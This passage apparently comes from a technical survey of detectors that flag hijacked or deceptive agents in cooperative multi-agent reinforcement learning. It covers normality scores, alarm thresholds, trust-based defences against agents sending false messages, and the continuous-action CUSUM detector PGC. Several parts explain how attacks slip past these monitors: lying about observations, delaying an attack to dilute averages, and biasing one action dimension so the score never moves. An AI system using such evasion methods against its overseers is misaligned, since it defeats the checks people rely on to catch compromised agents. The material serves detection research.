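The predictor's uncertainty does not always come from randomness in the teammate's behaviour. A trained QMIX agent picks the action with the highest value, so its history determines its next move. An observer with the same history and a copy of the agent's network could predict the move exactly. In practice the observer has a different history, and an ideal predictor would have to average over everything that the teammate might have seen:

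$$p_t^{ij}(a) = \sum_{\tau^j} P(\tau^j \mid \tau_t^i)\, \pi^j(a \mid \tau^j)$$

Here $P(\tau^j \mid \tau_t^i)$ is the probability that the teammate has history $\tau^j$, given the observer's own history, and $\pi^j(a \mid \tau^j)$ is the probability that the teammate's policy chooses action $a$ with that history.

*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same ingredients in the opposite direction, to infer from a teammate's action what the teammate has probably seen. Such beliefs are hard to calculate explicitly in practice, so the method uses recurrent networks to approximate them. The GRU in the 2023 detector similarly learns to predict actions without calculating the sum.

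Even a perfect predictor would fail if the teammate acted on information the observer could not infer. Suppose a teammate receives a private signal, heads or tails with equal probability, that shows which of two doors is about to open. It normally goes left on heads and right on tails. An attacker who takes control makes it do the reverse, so it always goes to the wrong door.

An observer that cannot see the signal sees both the normal and the compromised teammate go left half the time and right half the time. The predictor gives each direction a probability of 0.5, so every move scores $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$. Watching for longer does not help, because the two teammates produce the same pattern of moves. If a central observer received the signal and gave the correct direction a probability of 0.99, each wrong turn would score $\ln(0.01/0.99) \approx -4.60$.

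Most real cases would lie in between. Suppose the observer has enough information to guess the signal correctly 80% of the time. Its predictor then gives the expected direction a probability of 0.8, and a move in the other direction scores $\ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.39$. A normal teammate moves in the other direction 20% of the time, so its score averages −0.28. The compromised teammate does so 80% of the time, and its score averages −1.11. The observer could tell them apart after enough steps, though more slowly than a central observer could.

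Kazari and colleagues accept that agents cannot be expected to detect anomalies in each other's behaviour if their observations have too little in common. This limitation comes partly from how the detector scores actions. It scores each action using only what the observer knew at the time, and it never revises the score, even if the observer later sees evidence that its teammate took a wrong turn, such as the right-hand door opening. The detector also ignores the team's reward, which would fall if the teammate kept choosing the wrong door, although a lower reward alone would not show which agent was responsible.

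### Teammates that share a policy

When all members of a team use the same policy, each already has a model of the others and does not need to train a predictor. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced a method in which an agent uses its own policy to predict another agent's actions. The agent does not know the other's goal, so it searches for the goal that best explains the actions it has seen.

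*A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication* (Piazza and Behzadan, 2023) turned this idea into a defence for teams that exchange messages. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. An agent pursuing its own reward can learn to send false messages that mislead the team. To guard against this, each agent works out what it would have done in a teammate's place, and ignores messages from teammates whose actions do not match.

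The defence requires each agent to send its raw observation instead of an encoded message, so that others can put themselves in its position. Each agent also has to keep its critic, the network that estimates the value of actions during training, which designers normally discard before deployment. The procedure has four steps:

1. The observer receives a teammate's reported observation $o'$ and sees the action $a$ that the teammate takes.
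2. Its critic calculates the gap $\max_{a'} A(o', a') - A(o', a)$, where the advantage $A$ measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. If the gap is no larger than a threshold $\rho$, the observer counts the action as consistent, and otherwise as inconsistent.
3. The observer checks whether its own policy would have chosen the same action. If so, it raises its trust in the teammate by $s \cdot c/t$, where $c$ is the number of consistent actions so far, $t$ is the time step and $s$ is a constant. If not, it lowers its trust by $s \cdot d/t$, where $d$ is the number of inconsistent actions.
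4. It uses or ignores the teammate's messages depending on its trust, which starts at 1.

The gap in step 2 is closely related to the normality score. The gap is 0 for the best action, and the normality score is 0 for the most likely one. If a policy chose actions with probabilities proportional to $e^{A/T}$ for some constant $T$, the normality score would be exactly $-1/T$ times the gap. In general the two differ, because the gap measures how much worse an action is than the best one, while the normality score measures how unusual it is. An odd but harmless move would have a small gap but a low normality score, which counts against the teammate.

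Piazza and Behzadan set $s$ to 3.7, which makes trust very sensitive to inconsistent actions early in the episode. A single inconsistent action at step 2 lowers trust by $3.7 \times 1/2 = 1.85$, from 1 to −0.85, while a first inconsistent action at step 100 lowers it by only 0.037. Trust is meant to be a probability, but the published algorithm has no rule to keep it between 0 and 1. Without an upper limit, a teammate that behaved well for 50 steps would gain so much trust that an attack starting then could go unpunished for a long time. With a limit of 1, five inconsistent actions in a row would bring its trust down to 0.

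They tested the defence on a task where a team tries to cover as much of a grid as possible. They trained five cooperative agents for 6 million steps, then trained a self-interested agent for another 6 million against the fixed team. In the tests, three cooperative agents worked alongside the self-interested one. With the defence, the team covered about as much of the grid as it did with a message filter, a network that learns what normal messages look like and rejects unusual ones.

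Piazza and Behzadan then let the cooperative agents adapt to the self-interested agent for 6 million more steps. Their messages changed, and the filter, which was trained on the old messages, became ineffective. The theory-of-mind defence worked as well as before. It compares actions with the observer's current policy, so it stays up to date as the team trains, whereas the predictors of Kazari and colleagues would need retraining.

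The defence wrongly distrusted cooperative agents more often than it wrongly trusted the self-interested one, and Piazza and Behzadan conclude that it tends towards distrust. But each cooperative agent had two cooperative teammates and one self-interested teammate, so it had twice as many chances to distrust wrongly as to trust wrongly. Piazza and Behzadan report average error counts and F1 scores but no AUC, so one cannot compare the defence directly with the 2023 detector.

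They also found that the self-interested agent did most of its damage through false messages. When it sent correct ones, the team did about as well as when it sent none. This explains why ignoring its messages was enough. The StarCraft attackers did their damage by deserting the fight, and their teams exchanged no messages to ignore.

Agents could in principle solve the problem of the private signal by reporting their observations. If a teammate reports heads and then goes right, an observer with the same policy will notice the mistake. But an attacker who controls the teammate could make it report tails whenever the signal was heads. Every wrong turn would then look correct, because the defence tests whether an agent's actions fit its messages. Piazza and Behzadan assume that a third party can verify the agents' locations, which would limit such lies but not rule them out. An observation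 attack (OBS) could defeat the defence even if every agent reports honestly, just as it could mislead a central observer that relies on the agents' reports.

A detector can also use messages without assuming their content is true. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) studied traffic lights that learn to communicate, and combined features of each agent's behaviour with statistics on the weight the trained communication system gives to its links. On a grid of 25 agents, the combined method reached an AUC of 0.843 against an attack that flipped observations, while behavioural features alone reached 0.917 against a coordinated attack. On a grid of 100 agents, the combined method reached 0.982 against both coordinated attacks and attacks that fixed an agent's action. Murimi warns that claims of resilience need separate tests for each type of attack, since it is otherwise unclear which evidence the detection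 relied on.

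## Alarm thresholds and results in StarCraft, particle and foraging tasks (2023)

The normality score rates one action at a time. A normal agent takes an unlikely action now and then, so Kazari and colleagues raise an alarm only when a teammate's average score is low. At step $t$, observer $i$ averages the scores of teammate $j$ over a window of the last $w$ steps:

$$c_t^{ij} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t} z_l^{ij}$$

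Until $w$ steps have passed, the observer averages over all steps so far. It treats the teammate as compromised if $c_t^{ij}$ falls below a threshold $\beta^{ij}$ at any step. Kazari and colleagues used an infinite window for their main results, so the average always covered the whole episode up to that point.

### How window length affects detection

Suppose normal steps score −0.5 on average, attacked steps score −3, and the threshold is −1. An attack starts after 50 normal steps. After $k$ attacked steps, the average over the whole episode is

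$$\frac{50 \times (-0.5) + k \times (-3)}{50 + k},$$

which first falls below −1 when $k = 13$. The 50 normal steps dilute the evidence. A 10-step window needs only 3 attacked steps, because 7 normal and 3 attacked steps average −1.25. The table gives the number of attacked steps needed for other starting times:

| Normal steps before the attack | Whole-episode average | 50-step window | 10-step window |
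|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| 200 | 51 | 11 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 251 | 11 | 3 |

With the whole-episode average, the alarm comes about one step later for every four normal steps before the attack. This delay matters little in a short game, but if a team of delivery robots had worked normally for 10,000 steps, an attacker could control one of them for about 2,500 steps before the average crossed the threshold.

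Short windows cause more false alarms because their averages fluctuate more. If single-step scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, an average over $m$ steps has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$, or 0.32 for 10 steps and 0.14 for 50. The threshold of −1 is 0.5 below the normal average, which is 1.6 standard deviations for the 10-step window and 3.5 for the 50-step window. If the averages follow a bell curve, a normal agent's average is below the threshold about 6% of the time with a 10-step window and about 0.02% of the time with a 50-step window.

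The defender can lower the threshold to offset the extra false alarms from a shorter window. To have as few false alarms as the 50-step window, the 10-step window would need a threshold of about −1.6, and would then take 5 attacked steps instead of 3 to raise an alarm. A 2-step window would need a threshold of about −3, which is the average score of an attacked step, so about half of all attacked pairs of steps would not trigger an alarm.

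The whole-episode average is also unreliable at the start of an episode, when it covers only a few steps. At the first step it is a single score, and with the five-action probabilities from the earlier example (0.70, 0.20, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02), a normal agent would score below −1 on its first move 30% of the time. The published rule has no waiting period, so the threshold has to be low enough that these early fluctuations don't trigger false alarms, which makes the detector less sensitive for the rest of the episode.

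### One alarm or several

In the 2023 tests, an attack counted as detected as soon as any agent other than the victim raised an alarm. More observers make it more likely that one of them notices an attack, but they also produce more false alarms. Suppose nine observers watch one teammate, and each raises a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes. If their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

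$$1 - 0.99^9 \approx 8.6\%.$$

Each observer would need a false positive rate of about 0.11% to keep the joint rate at 1%. In a real team, every agent would also have to watch every other. A team of ten has 90 observer-teammate pairs, and with a 1% false positive rate for each pair, about 60% of normal episodes would contain a false alarm.

In practice the observers' errors are not independent, since they all judge the same action. A Marine's rare but harmless move will probably surprise all its teammates at once. The joint false-alarm rate for nine observers would then be between 1% and 8.6%. In StarCraft it may be close to the lower end, because the agents see much the same things, as Ellis and colleagues found.

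The team could also require several observers to agree. With nine independent observers at 1%, the chance that at least two raise a false alarm in the same episode is about 0.34%. But if the observers all make the same mistakes, requiring agreement removes hardly any false alarms. Kazari and colleagues mention this option in their 2025 paper, but they again tested only the rule that one alarm is enough.

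Waiting for a second observer to raise an alarm delays detection, especially in small teams. Suppose each observer has a 20% chance of raising an alarm at each attacked step, independently of the others. With nine observers, the first alarm comes after 1.2 steps on average and the second after 1.6. With two observers, as in the predator-prey game Simple Tag, the first comes after 2.8 steps and the second after 7.2, in episodes that last 25 steps.

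Even so, a second alarm may be necessary if the compromised agent can accuse others. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai, 2016) studied a similar problem, in which sensors report a change to a central unit and an adversary controls up to $M$ of them. One of its rules waits until $M+1$ sensors have raised an alarm, so the compromised sensors cannot cause a false alarm by themselves. The rule also needs at least $M+1$ honest sensors to notice the change. If one of three predators in Simple Tag might be compromised, both of the others would have to raise an alarm before the team acted.

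Adding up the evidence is faster in larger groups. Fellouris and colleagues also analysed a rule in which each sensor keeps a running sum that grows while its readings look abnormal. The central unit ignores the $M$ largest sums, which may come from compromised sensors, and adds up the rest. With nine sensors, one compromised and the other eight affected by the change, this rule would detect the change about seven times as fast as waiting for two alarms, when false alarms have to be very rare. The result assumes that the honest sensors' readings are independent, so teammates watching the same action would gain less. They would also have to exchange their sums, not just their alarms.

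### Results on four tasks

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on two StarCraft maps, Simple Tag and a foraging game:

- On 2s3z, five agents fight an identical enemy force.
- On MMM, ten agents control seven Marines, two Marauders and a Medivac, a flying unit that heals others. The enemy has the same units.
- In Simple Tag, three trained predators chase a prey.
- In Level-Based Foraging, five agents collect four food items on an 8-by-8 grid. Agents and items have levels, and a group can pick up an item only if its combined level is high enough.

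The StarCraft and Simple Tag teams learned with QMIX, and the foraging team with MAA2C, which trains each agent's policy using a central critic. Kazari and colleagues ran 400 episodes for each attack.

They trained the hostile policy of the direct-action attack (ACT) for 20,000 episodes. For the observation attack (OBS), they used the 2020 method of Lin and colleagues. Neither attacker tries to avoid detection. The AUCs with the whole-episode average were:

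| Task | ACT | OBS |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 2s3z | 1 | 0.999 |
| StarCraft, MMM | 1 | 0.999 |
| Simple Tag | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.979 | 0.873 |

OBS was never easier to detect than ACT. Kazari and colleagues do not explain why, but one likely reason is that OBS controls the victim only indirectly. When a false observation fails to produce the intended action, the victim may act normally, which raises its average score.

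The strong StarCraft results may partly reflect unusually favourable maps, since a team that repeats nearly fixed moves is easy to predict. Ellis and colleagues found that QMIX agents that knew only their identity and the time step did well on MMM2, a harder map where the same ten allied units face twelve enemies. They also found that, even with all information about the units hidden, a network could estimate the team value that QMIX learns with an error of about 15% at worst and 5–10% for most of the episode. Kazari and colleagues could have checked how much their detector's performance depended on this regularity by testing a predictor that receives only the time step.

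Victims that hide may also have been easier to catch in the simulator than elsewhere. In StarCraft, only dead units take the "no-op" action (*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). If the teammates that disappear from view in normal play are mostly dead, the predictor will learn to expect "no-op" from any teammate out of sight. A living victim that moves around out of sight would then get a very low score, if the detector took the victim's actions from the simulator's records.

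The 2023 paper reports no results for other detectors on these tasks, so it does not show how much the normality score or the recurrent network contributed to detection. A plain log-probability score, for example, might have done as well on the StarCraft maps.

### How quickly the alarm goes off

Kazari and colleagues define the time to detection as the average number of steps from the start of the attack to the alarm. If the detector misses an attack, they count the steps to the end of the episode. On MMM, where episodes last up to 150 steps, the detector caught both the ACT and OBS attacks in under 10 steps on average, with a false positive rate close to 0.

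Detection in Simple Tag took longer relative to the length of the episode. Kazari and colleagues give two reasons:

- StarCraft agents have more than ten possible actions, and the predictor gives some of them very low probabilities. An attacker that ignores the detector will probably choose one of these soon. If an action has a probability of 0.001 and the most likely one has 0.9, its score is $\ln(0.001/0.9) \approx -6.8$.
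- Agents in Simple Tag have only five actions, and their first moves are nearly random. If the probabilities range from 0.18 to 0.22, even the least likely action scores only $\ln(0.18/0.22) \approx -0.2$.

The early moves also delay the alarm when scores are averaged over the whole episode. Suppose the first five steps score 0, later attacked steps score −2, and the threshold is −1. The average then falls below the threshold after six attacked steps, so the alarm goes off at step 11 of 25.

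The time to detection is hard to interpret when the detector misses some attacks, because the average counts each missed attack as the full episode length. For example, a detector that caught 80% of attacks after 5 steps and missed the rest in 25-step episodes would have a time to detection of 9 steps, although it detected no attack at step 9.

Kazari and colleagues also varied the window length on MMM with the false positive rate fixed at 1%. Detection was slower with short windows because they needed a much lower threshold to prevent false alarms. This agrees with the earlier calculation and means that the extra fluctuation of short windows mattered more on this map than the dilution in long ones.

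An attack that starts at the first step is easier to detect because no normal steps dilute the average. Kazari and colleagues therefore also started attacks at a random step in the first half of the episode. On MMM, detection then took longer, up to about 20 steps, and was noticeably weaker overall. In Simple Tag the change made little difference, which they attributed to the nearly random first moves. An attack that starts after 12 of the 25 steps should still be harder to detect, since the detector has less time and the average includes more normal steps.

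A fast alarm does not guarantee that the team recovers. Kazari and colleagues mention removing the victim or changing the other agents' policies, but tested neither. On 2s3z, removing the victim would leave four agents against five enemies. The team that Lin and colleagues attacked rarely won even when its victim merely acted at random, so detecting the compromised agent may not be enough to win.

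### What the AUC leaves out

Two detectors with the same AUC can catch very different shares of attacks at the same false positive rate. Suppose detector A catches 96% of attacks without any false alarms, and catches the rest only if it raises an alarm in every episode. Detector B catches nothing until its false positive rate reaches 4%, and then catches everything. Both have an AUC of 0.96, the same as OBS in Simple Tag. A user who can tolerate false alarms in only 1% of episodes would catch 96% of attacks with A and none with B.

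The AUC also does not provide a threshold, so a defender has to choose one in advance, usually without examples of the attack. The simplest way is to record the lowest average any observer reaches in each normal episode and set the threshold so that only 1% of these episodes fall below it. Later methods aim to guarantee the false positive rate.

With 400 normal episodes, this estimate would be rough, because the lowest 1% would be only four episodes. A threshold that gave four false alarms in 400 episodes could have an actual false positive rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%. Even with no false alarms, the actual rate could be about 0.75%.

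In 2026, Murimi also used AUC as the main measure for detecting compromised traffic lights. To calculate precision and recall, Murimi told the detector what share of the agents was compromised, and it flagged that share of agents, starting with the most suspicious. A real operator would not know this share, and Murimi leaves the choice of a deployment threshold to future work.

### Harmless changes in a teammate

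Kazari and colleagues measured false alarms only with the team and task the predictors were trained on. In deployment, engineers may update an agent's software, replace a broken robot or move the team to another site. The detector measures how unusual an agent's behaviour is, so it may flag these harmless changes as attacks.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) notes that agents that learn by playing with one another often settle on arbitrary conventions that work only within their own team. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) tested this with five algorithms, including QMIX, on StarCraft maps and a particle task. It mixed agents from teams trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. The mixed teams earned less reward overall than teams that had trained together.

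Suppose a team has learned to pass obstacles on the right, and the predictor gives a move to the right a probability of 0.9 and a move to the left 0.1. A move to the left scores $\ln(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.20$. A normal teammate goes left 10% of the time, so its average score is −0.22. A replacement teammate from a team that learned to pass on the left goes left 90% of the time, so its average score is −1.98. With a threshold of −1, the observers would report the replacement as compromised.

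An alarm might still be useful, since the replacement could collide with its teammates. But the right response would be to train the agents together, and a team that suspected an attack might instead shut the replacement down. Other changes would be harmless, such as an update that makes an agent avoid obstacles earlier, but the score cannot distinguish them from an attack.

The defender could retrain the predictors after every change, but this would be slow and would work only for changes the defender knows about. It would also be risky if an attacker already controlled an agent, because the predictors would then be trained to treat that agent's behaviour as normal.

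Team reward could provide a second signal. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) used it to detect changes in a task while the agents were still learning. In the task, a speaker sees the colour of the target landmark and sends a message to a listener, which has to move there. Halfway through 40,000 episodes, the researchers changed either the colours of the landmarks or the rule that decides which landmark earns reward.

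Their method averages the team's total reward over the last eight episodes, then measures how strongly this average fluctuates. A statistical test compares the ten latest values with earlier ones and raises an alarm if the distributions differ enough. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva also tested simpler versions, with three runs for each result:

| Version | Episodes until detection, reward change | False alarms before the change | Episodes until detection, colour change | False alarms before the change |
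|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 251 | 10.7 | 262 | 8.3 |
| Average reward only | 104 | 298 | 52 | 300 |
| Unprocessed reward | 18,424 (1 of 3 runs) | 0 | 4,178 (1 of 3 runs) | 0.3 |

Averaging alone had the shortest delays, 52 and 104 episodes, but these are no evidence that it detected the changes. It raised about 300 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, or about one every 67, and an alarm going off at random at that rate would also go off about 67 episodes after a change. The full method raised a false alarm only about every 2,000 episodes, so its delay of about 250 episodes is much shorter than chance would produce.

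The reward signal is far too slow to replace the predictors, which caught attacks within a single episode, and it does not identify the agent responsible. It could still help interpret an alarm. If a teammate's behaviour has changed but the team's reward has stayed the same for hundreds of episodes, the change is probably harmless. This approach has limits, because the colour change had only a subtle effect on average reward even though the agents had to learn a new way of communicating.

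SMACv2, the successor to the StarCraft benchmark, would be a good test of ordinary variation. Ellis and colleagues designed it to randomize team composition and starting positions in each episode, which prevents agents from winning by repeating fixed sequences of moves. A predictor would have to use the observer's view, and its predictions would probably be less certain. The benchmark also has an optional mode in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it when it is in range. A teammate might then attack an enemy that the observer cannot see, and the observer could not tell whether the attack was sensible or harmful.

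Researchers use SMACv2 to test training methods that make teams more robust, including the one in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the 2023 detector on SMACv2 or with updated teammates. The 2025 study by Kazari and colleagues does not test updated teammates either, because its predictors learned from the same policies that the team used in the tests. The most informative experiment would replace one agent with a harmless version trained from another random seed and count the alarms.

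## Extending the score to continuous actions (2025)

The 2023 detector works only for agents that choose from a list of actions, such as a soldier that can move, attack or stop. Many machines can instead choose any value within a range, such as a robot setting the force in each of its motors or a power grid controller setting a voltage. In August 2025 Kazari and colleagues published PGC (Parameterized Gaussian CUSUM), a detector for such agents. It still scores a teammate's action against a prediction, but the predictor outputs a bell curve instead of a list of probabilities, and a running sum replaces the window average.

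### Why a list of actions does not suit a motor

When actions are continuous, the probability of any exact action, such as a motor receiving 0.3718 units of force, is zero. One fix is to divide each motor's range into intervals and treat every combination of intervals as one action. If an agent sets $d$ numbers at each step (its action dimensions) and each has $Q$ intervals, the 2023 predictor needs $Q^d$ outputs, one for each combination.

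With three intervals per dimension, a 5-dimensional action space needs $3^5 = 243$ outputs and a 9-dimensional one needs 19,683. A simulated humanoid in *Action Branching Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) has 17 action dimensions with 33 levels each, which gives about $6.5 \times 10^{25}$ possible actions.

Three intervals are also too coarse. If a motor accepts values from −1 to 1, each interval is about 0.67 wide, so 0.35 and 1 fall in the same one. An attacker could replace a gentle push with a full one without changing anything the detector measures, while a harmless change from 0.32 to 0.35 would count as a different action. Ten intervals would be better, but in five dimensions they give 100,000 combinations. Kazari and colleagues trained their predictors for the game Simple Tag on 20,000 episodes of 25 steps, which would leave an average of five examples per combination.

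Predicting each dimension separately takes less computation, because the number of outputs grows with $Q \times d$. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space for On-Policy Optimization* (2019) uses this method to choose actions. An agent's designer can have it draw each number independently, given what it sees, but an observer cannot decide how its teammate acts. Suppose a walking robot pushes harder with both legs whenever it feels its load tilt. An observer that cannot feel the tilt will see the two forces rise and fall together, and separate predictions would miss this correlation.

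*Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (2021) instead learns a small set of typical actions from recorded behaviour. The size of the set depends on how varied the behaviour is rather than on the number of action dimensions. This helps an agent choose good actions, but it would probably make a poor detector. Rounding a hostile action to the nearest typical one would discard the size of the rounding error, which is the evidence needed for detection.

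### Predicting a bell curve

PGC's predictor is a recurrent network that reads the observer's history $\tau_t^i$ and outputs a multivariate Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in $d$ dimensions, over the teammate's next action. Two quantities define this distribution. The mean $\mu$ is the most likely action, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each dimension and the extent to which each pair of dimensions varies together. The predicted density of an action $a$ is

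$$f(a) = (2\pi)^{-d/2} \det(\Sigma)^{-1/2} \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 (a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)\Big).$$

A network cannot output $\Sigma$ as a table of arbitrary numbers, because a covariance matrix must be symmetric and must give every combination of dimensions a positive variance. The network therefore outputs the Cholesky factor $L$, a matrix with zeros above its diagonal, and the detector computes $\Sigma = LL^\top$. For example,

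$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{gives}\quad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Any $L$ with a positive diagonal gives a valid covariance. Kazari and colleagues describe the entries of $L$ as unconstrained, but their training formula takes the logarithm of the diagonal entries, so an implementation has to keep those positive, for instance by passing them through an exponential.

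The mean needs $d$ outputs and $L$ needs $d(d+1)/2$. The table compares the total number of outputs for agents in the four environments that Kazari and colleagues used. In Pistonball, ten pistons move up and down to push a ball across the screen. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package, and each robot sets the force on two joints per leg. World Comm is a chase game in which a leader coordinates its team.

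| Agent | Action dimensions | Outputs with 3 intervals | Outputs with 10 intervals | Outputs with a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piston in Pistonball | 1 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Robot in Multiwalker | 4 | 81 | 10,000 | 14 |
| Predator in Simple Tag | 5 | 243 | 100,000 | 20 |
| Leader in World Comm | 9 | 19,683 | 1 billion | 54 |

As in 2023, the predictors learn from normal play after the team's policies are fixed. Training is by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network until the actions that the teammate really took have the highest possible density. Writing $y = L^{-1}(a-\mu)$ for the prediction error in units of the predicted spread, and $l_k$ for the diagonal entries of $L$, the network minimises the average of

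$$2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \ln l_k + y^\top y.$$

Widening the bell curve lowers $y^\top y$, because each error becomes smaller relative to the spread, but it raises the logarithms. In one dimension, if the network's errors have an average square of $e^2$, the best choice is $l = e$, so the network learns to output a spread equal to its typical error. It can learn a narrow spread for some situations and a wide one for others.

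Kazari and colleagues trained each predictor for 5,000 episodes in Multiwalker and Pistonball and 20,000 in the other two games. Each predictor's memory holds 128 numbers, or 256 in Pistonball. Agents in Pistonball receive images, so their predictors reuse the image-processing layers that the agents' policy networks had already learned.

### A score with a constant average

PGC defines the normality score as in 2023, with densities in place of probabilities. A Gaussian is highest at its mean, so the factors in front of the exponential cancel:

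$$z = \ln \frac{f(a)}{\max_x f(x)} = \ln\frac{f(a)}{f(\mu)} = -\tfrac12 (a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu) = -\tfrac12 D^2$$

Here $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lischke and colleagues also described in one account of their 2022 detector. They fitted one mean and one covariance to all prediction errors, whereas PGC predicts a new mean and covariance at every step. In one dimension, $D$ is the number of standard deviations between the action and the predicted mean. Suppose the predicted movement of a piston has a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. A move of 0.45 is 1.5 standard deviations away and scores $-1.5^2/2 \approx -1.13$. With a less certain prediction, whose standard deviation is 0.30, the same move would score −0.13.

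The covariance lets the score catch actions that look ordinary in each dimension but odd in combination. Suppose the forces on two joints each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. If a teammate applies 1.5 to both joints, the action scores about −1.2. If it applies 1.5 to one and −1.5 to the other, the action scores −22.5. A predictor that treated the joints as independent would give both actions −2.25.

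The average score of a normal teammate follows from the standardised errors $y$. If the prediction is correct, the $d$ components of $y$ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and $D^2 = y_1^2 + \dots + y_d^2$. Each square has an average of 1. Its variance is $E[y_k^4] - 1 = 3 - 1 = 2$, because the fourth moment of a standard bell curve is 3. Therefore

$$E[D^2] = d, \quad \mathrm{Var}(D^2) = 2d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad E[z] = -\frac d2, \quad \mathrm{Var}(z) = \frac14 \cdot 2d = \frac d2.$$

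Neither result depends on $\mu$ or $\Sigma$. A robot with four action dimensions has an average score of −2 whether the predicted distribution is narrow or very wide. The 2023 score lacked this property because probability distributions over discrete actions range from flat to sharply peaked, whereas all Gaussians with the same number of dimensions have the same shape once each is measured in its own standard deviations. The defender therefore knows in advance what a normal teammate's average score should be at every step, and can use the same alarm rule for the nearly random opening of a game and its predictable end.

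The average score is constant only for normal teammates. When the predictor is uncertain, a harmful action may fall well within the predicted spread and score no worse than usual, so an attacker can still deviate further without being detected in some situations than in others.

### A running sum on each side

Once the normal mean is constant, detecting an attack means detecting a shift in that mean. CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection, does this by adding up small deviations until their sum crosses a threshold. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a stream of random numbers whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 after 500 steps, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. The change is too small to see in the raw numbers, but the running sum stays near zero before it and climbs afterwards. With a threshold of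 2, CUSUM raises an alarm 60 steps after the change. A threshold of 1 would detect a change much sooner but would also raise a false alarm at step 112.

PGC keeps two such sums for each teammate. With $m = -d/2$, $\sigma = \sqrt{d/2}$ and a slack of $k$, both start at 0 and change at each step as follows:

$$S_t^- = \max\!\Big(0,\ S_{t-1}^- + \frac{m - z_t}{\sigma} - k\Big), \qquad S_t^+ = \max\!\Big(0,\ S_{t-1}^+ + \frac{z_t - m}{\sigma} - k\Big)$$

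The sum $S^-$ grows while the teammate's actions are farther from the prediction than normal, and $S^+$ grows while they are closer to it than normal. The observer raises an alarm when either sum exceeds its threshold. During normal play the deviations average zero, so the slack lowers both sums by $k$ per step on average, and the maximum keeps them from going below zero.

For a robot with $d = 4$, $m = -2$ and $\sigma \approx 1.41$. Suppose the slack is 0.5, the threshold is 10 on both sides, and an attacker makes the robot act at a squared distance of 16 from the prediction at every step. Each action then scores −8, and $S^-$ grows by $(-2+8)/1.41 - 0.5 \approx 3.74$ per step. It reaches 3.74, 7.49 and then 11.23, so the alarm goes off at the third step.

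If the robot always takes the most likely action, every score is 0, the best possible, and $S^+$ grows by $2/1.41 - 0.5 \approx 0.91$ per step. It reaches 9.14 after ten steps, and the alarm goes off at the eleventh. A normal robot's actions would scatter around the prediction, so PGC can also catch a teammate that is too predictable, which the 2023 detector could not.

A single odd action has little effect. A normal robot with four dimensions reaches a squared distance of 16 about once in 330 steps, which raises $S^-$ by 3.74, and the slack removes this increase in seven or eight steps. One action would need a squared distance of about 34 to set off the alarm by itself, a value a normal robot reaches roughly once in a million steps. This fits *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing anomaly detectors in reinforcement learning, which describes CUSUM as suited to sustained changes and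 possibly worse on brief ones. Because the sum cannot fall below zero, a long run of normal steps before an attack does not slow its response, whereas the 2023 window average reacts more slowly when a long window includes many such steps.

The number of action dimensions, $d$, limits how fast $S^+$ can grow, because the best possible score is $\sqrt{d/2}$ standard deviations above the mean. That is 2.12 for nine dimensions but only 0.71 for one. A piston's action has one dimension, so $S^+$ would stay at zero with any slack above 0.71. This may be one reason why Kazari and colleagues used a slack of only 0.05 in Pistonball, compared with 0.5 in Multiwalker and World Comm and 0.75 in Simple Tag.

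The score also discards the direction of an error. Suppose an attacker makes the robot push one joint two standard deviations too hard at every step and leaves the other three joints as predicted. The squared distance is then 4 at every step, so each action scores −2 and neither sum leaves zero. A normal robot's errors would cancel out over time, but these always point the same way. A further running sum on the error in each joint, with the same slack and threshold, would therefore catch this attack at the seventh step. The change would add $d$ pairs of sums per teammate and some false alarms.

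### Why the classical guarantee does not apply

In its classical form, CUSUM adds the log-likelihood ratio $\ln(f_1/f_0)$ at each step, where $f_0$ is the distribution of the data before the change and $f_1$ the distribution after it. This ratio is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. Xie and colleagues explain that if all observations are independent and both distributions are known, CUSUM provably achieves essentially the shortest worst-case average delay for a given rate of false alarms. CUSUM is popular partly because of this result.

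A PGC observer has an estimate of $f_0$, its own prediction, but does not know how an attacker will act. Its sum $S^-$ does match the classical one for a particular kind of attack. Suppose the attacked teammate's actions keep the same centre but scatter more widely, with a covariance of $c\Sigma$ for some $c > 1$. Dividing the two Gaussian densities gives

$$\ln\frac{f_1(a)}{f_0(a)} = \Big(1 - \frac1c\Big)(-z) - \frac d2 \ln c,$$

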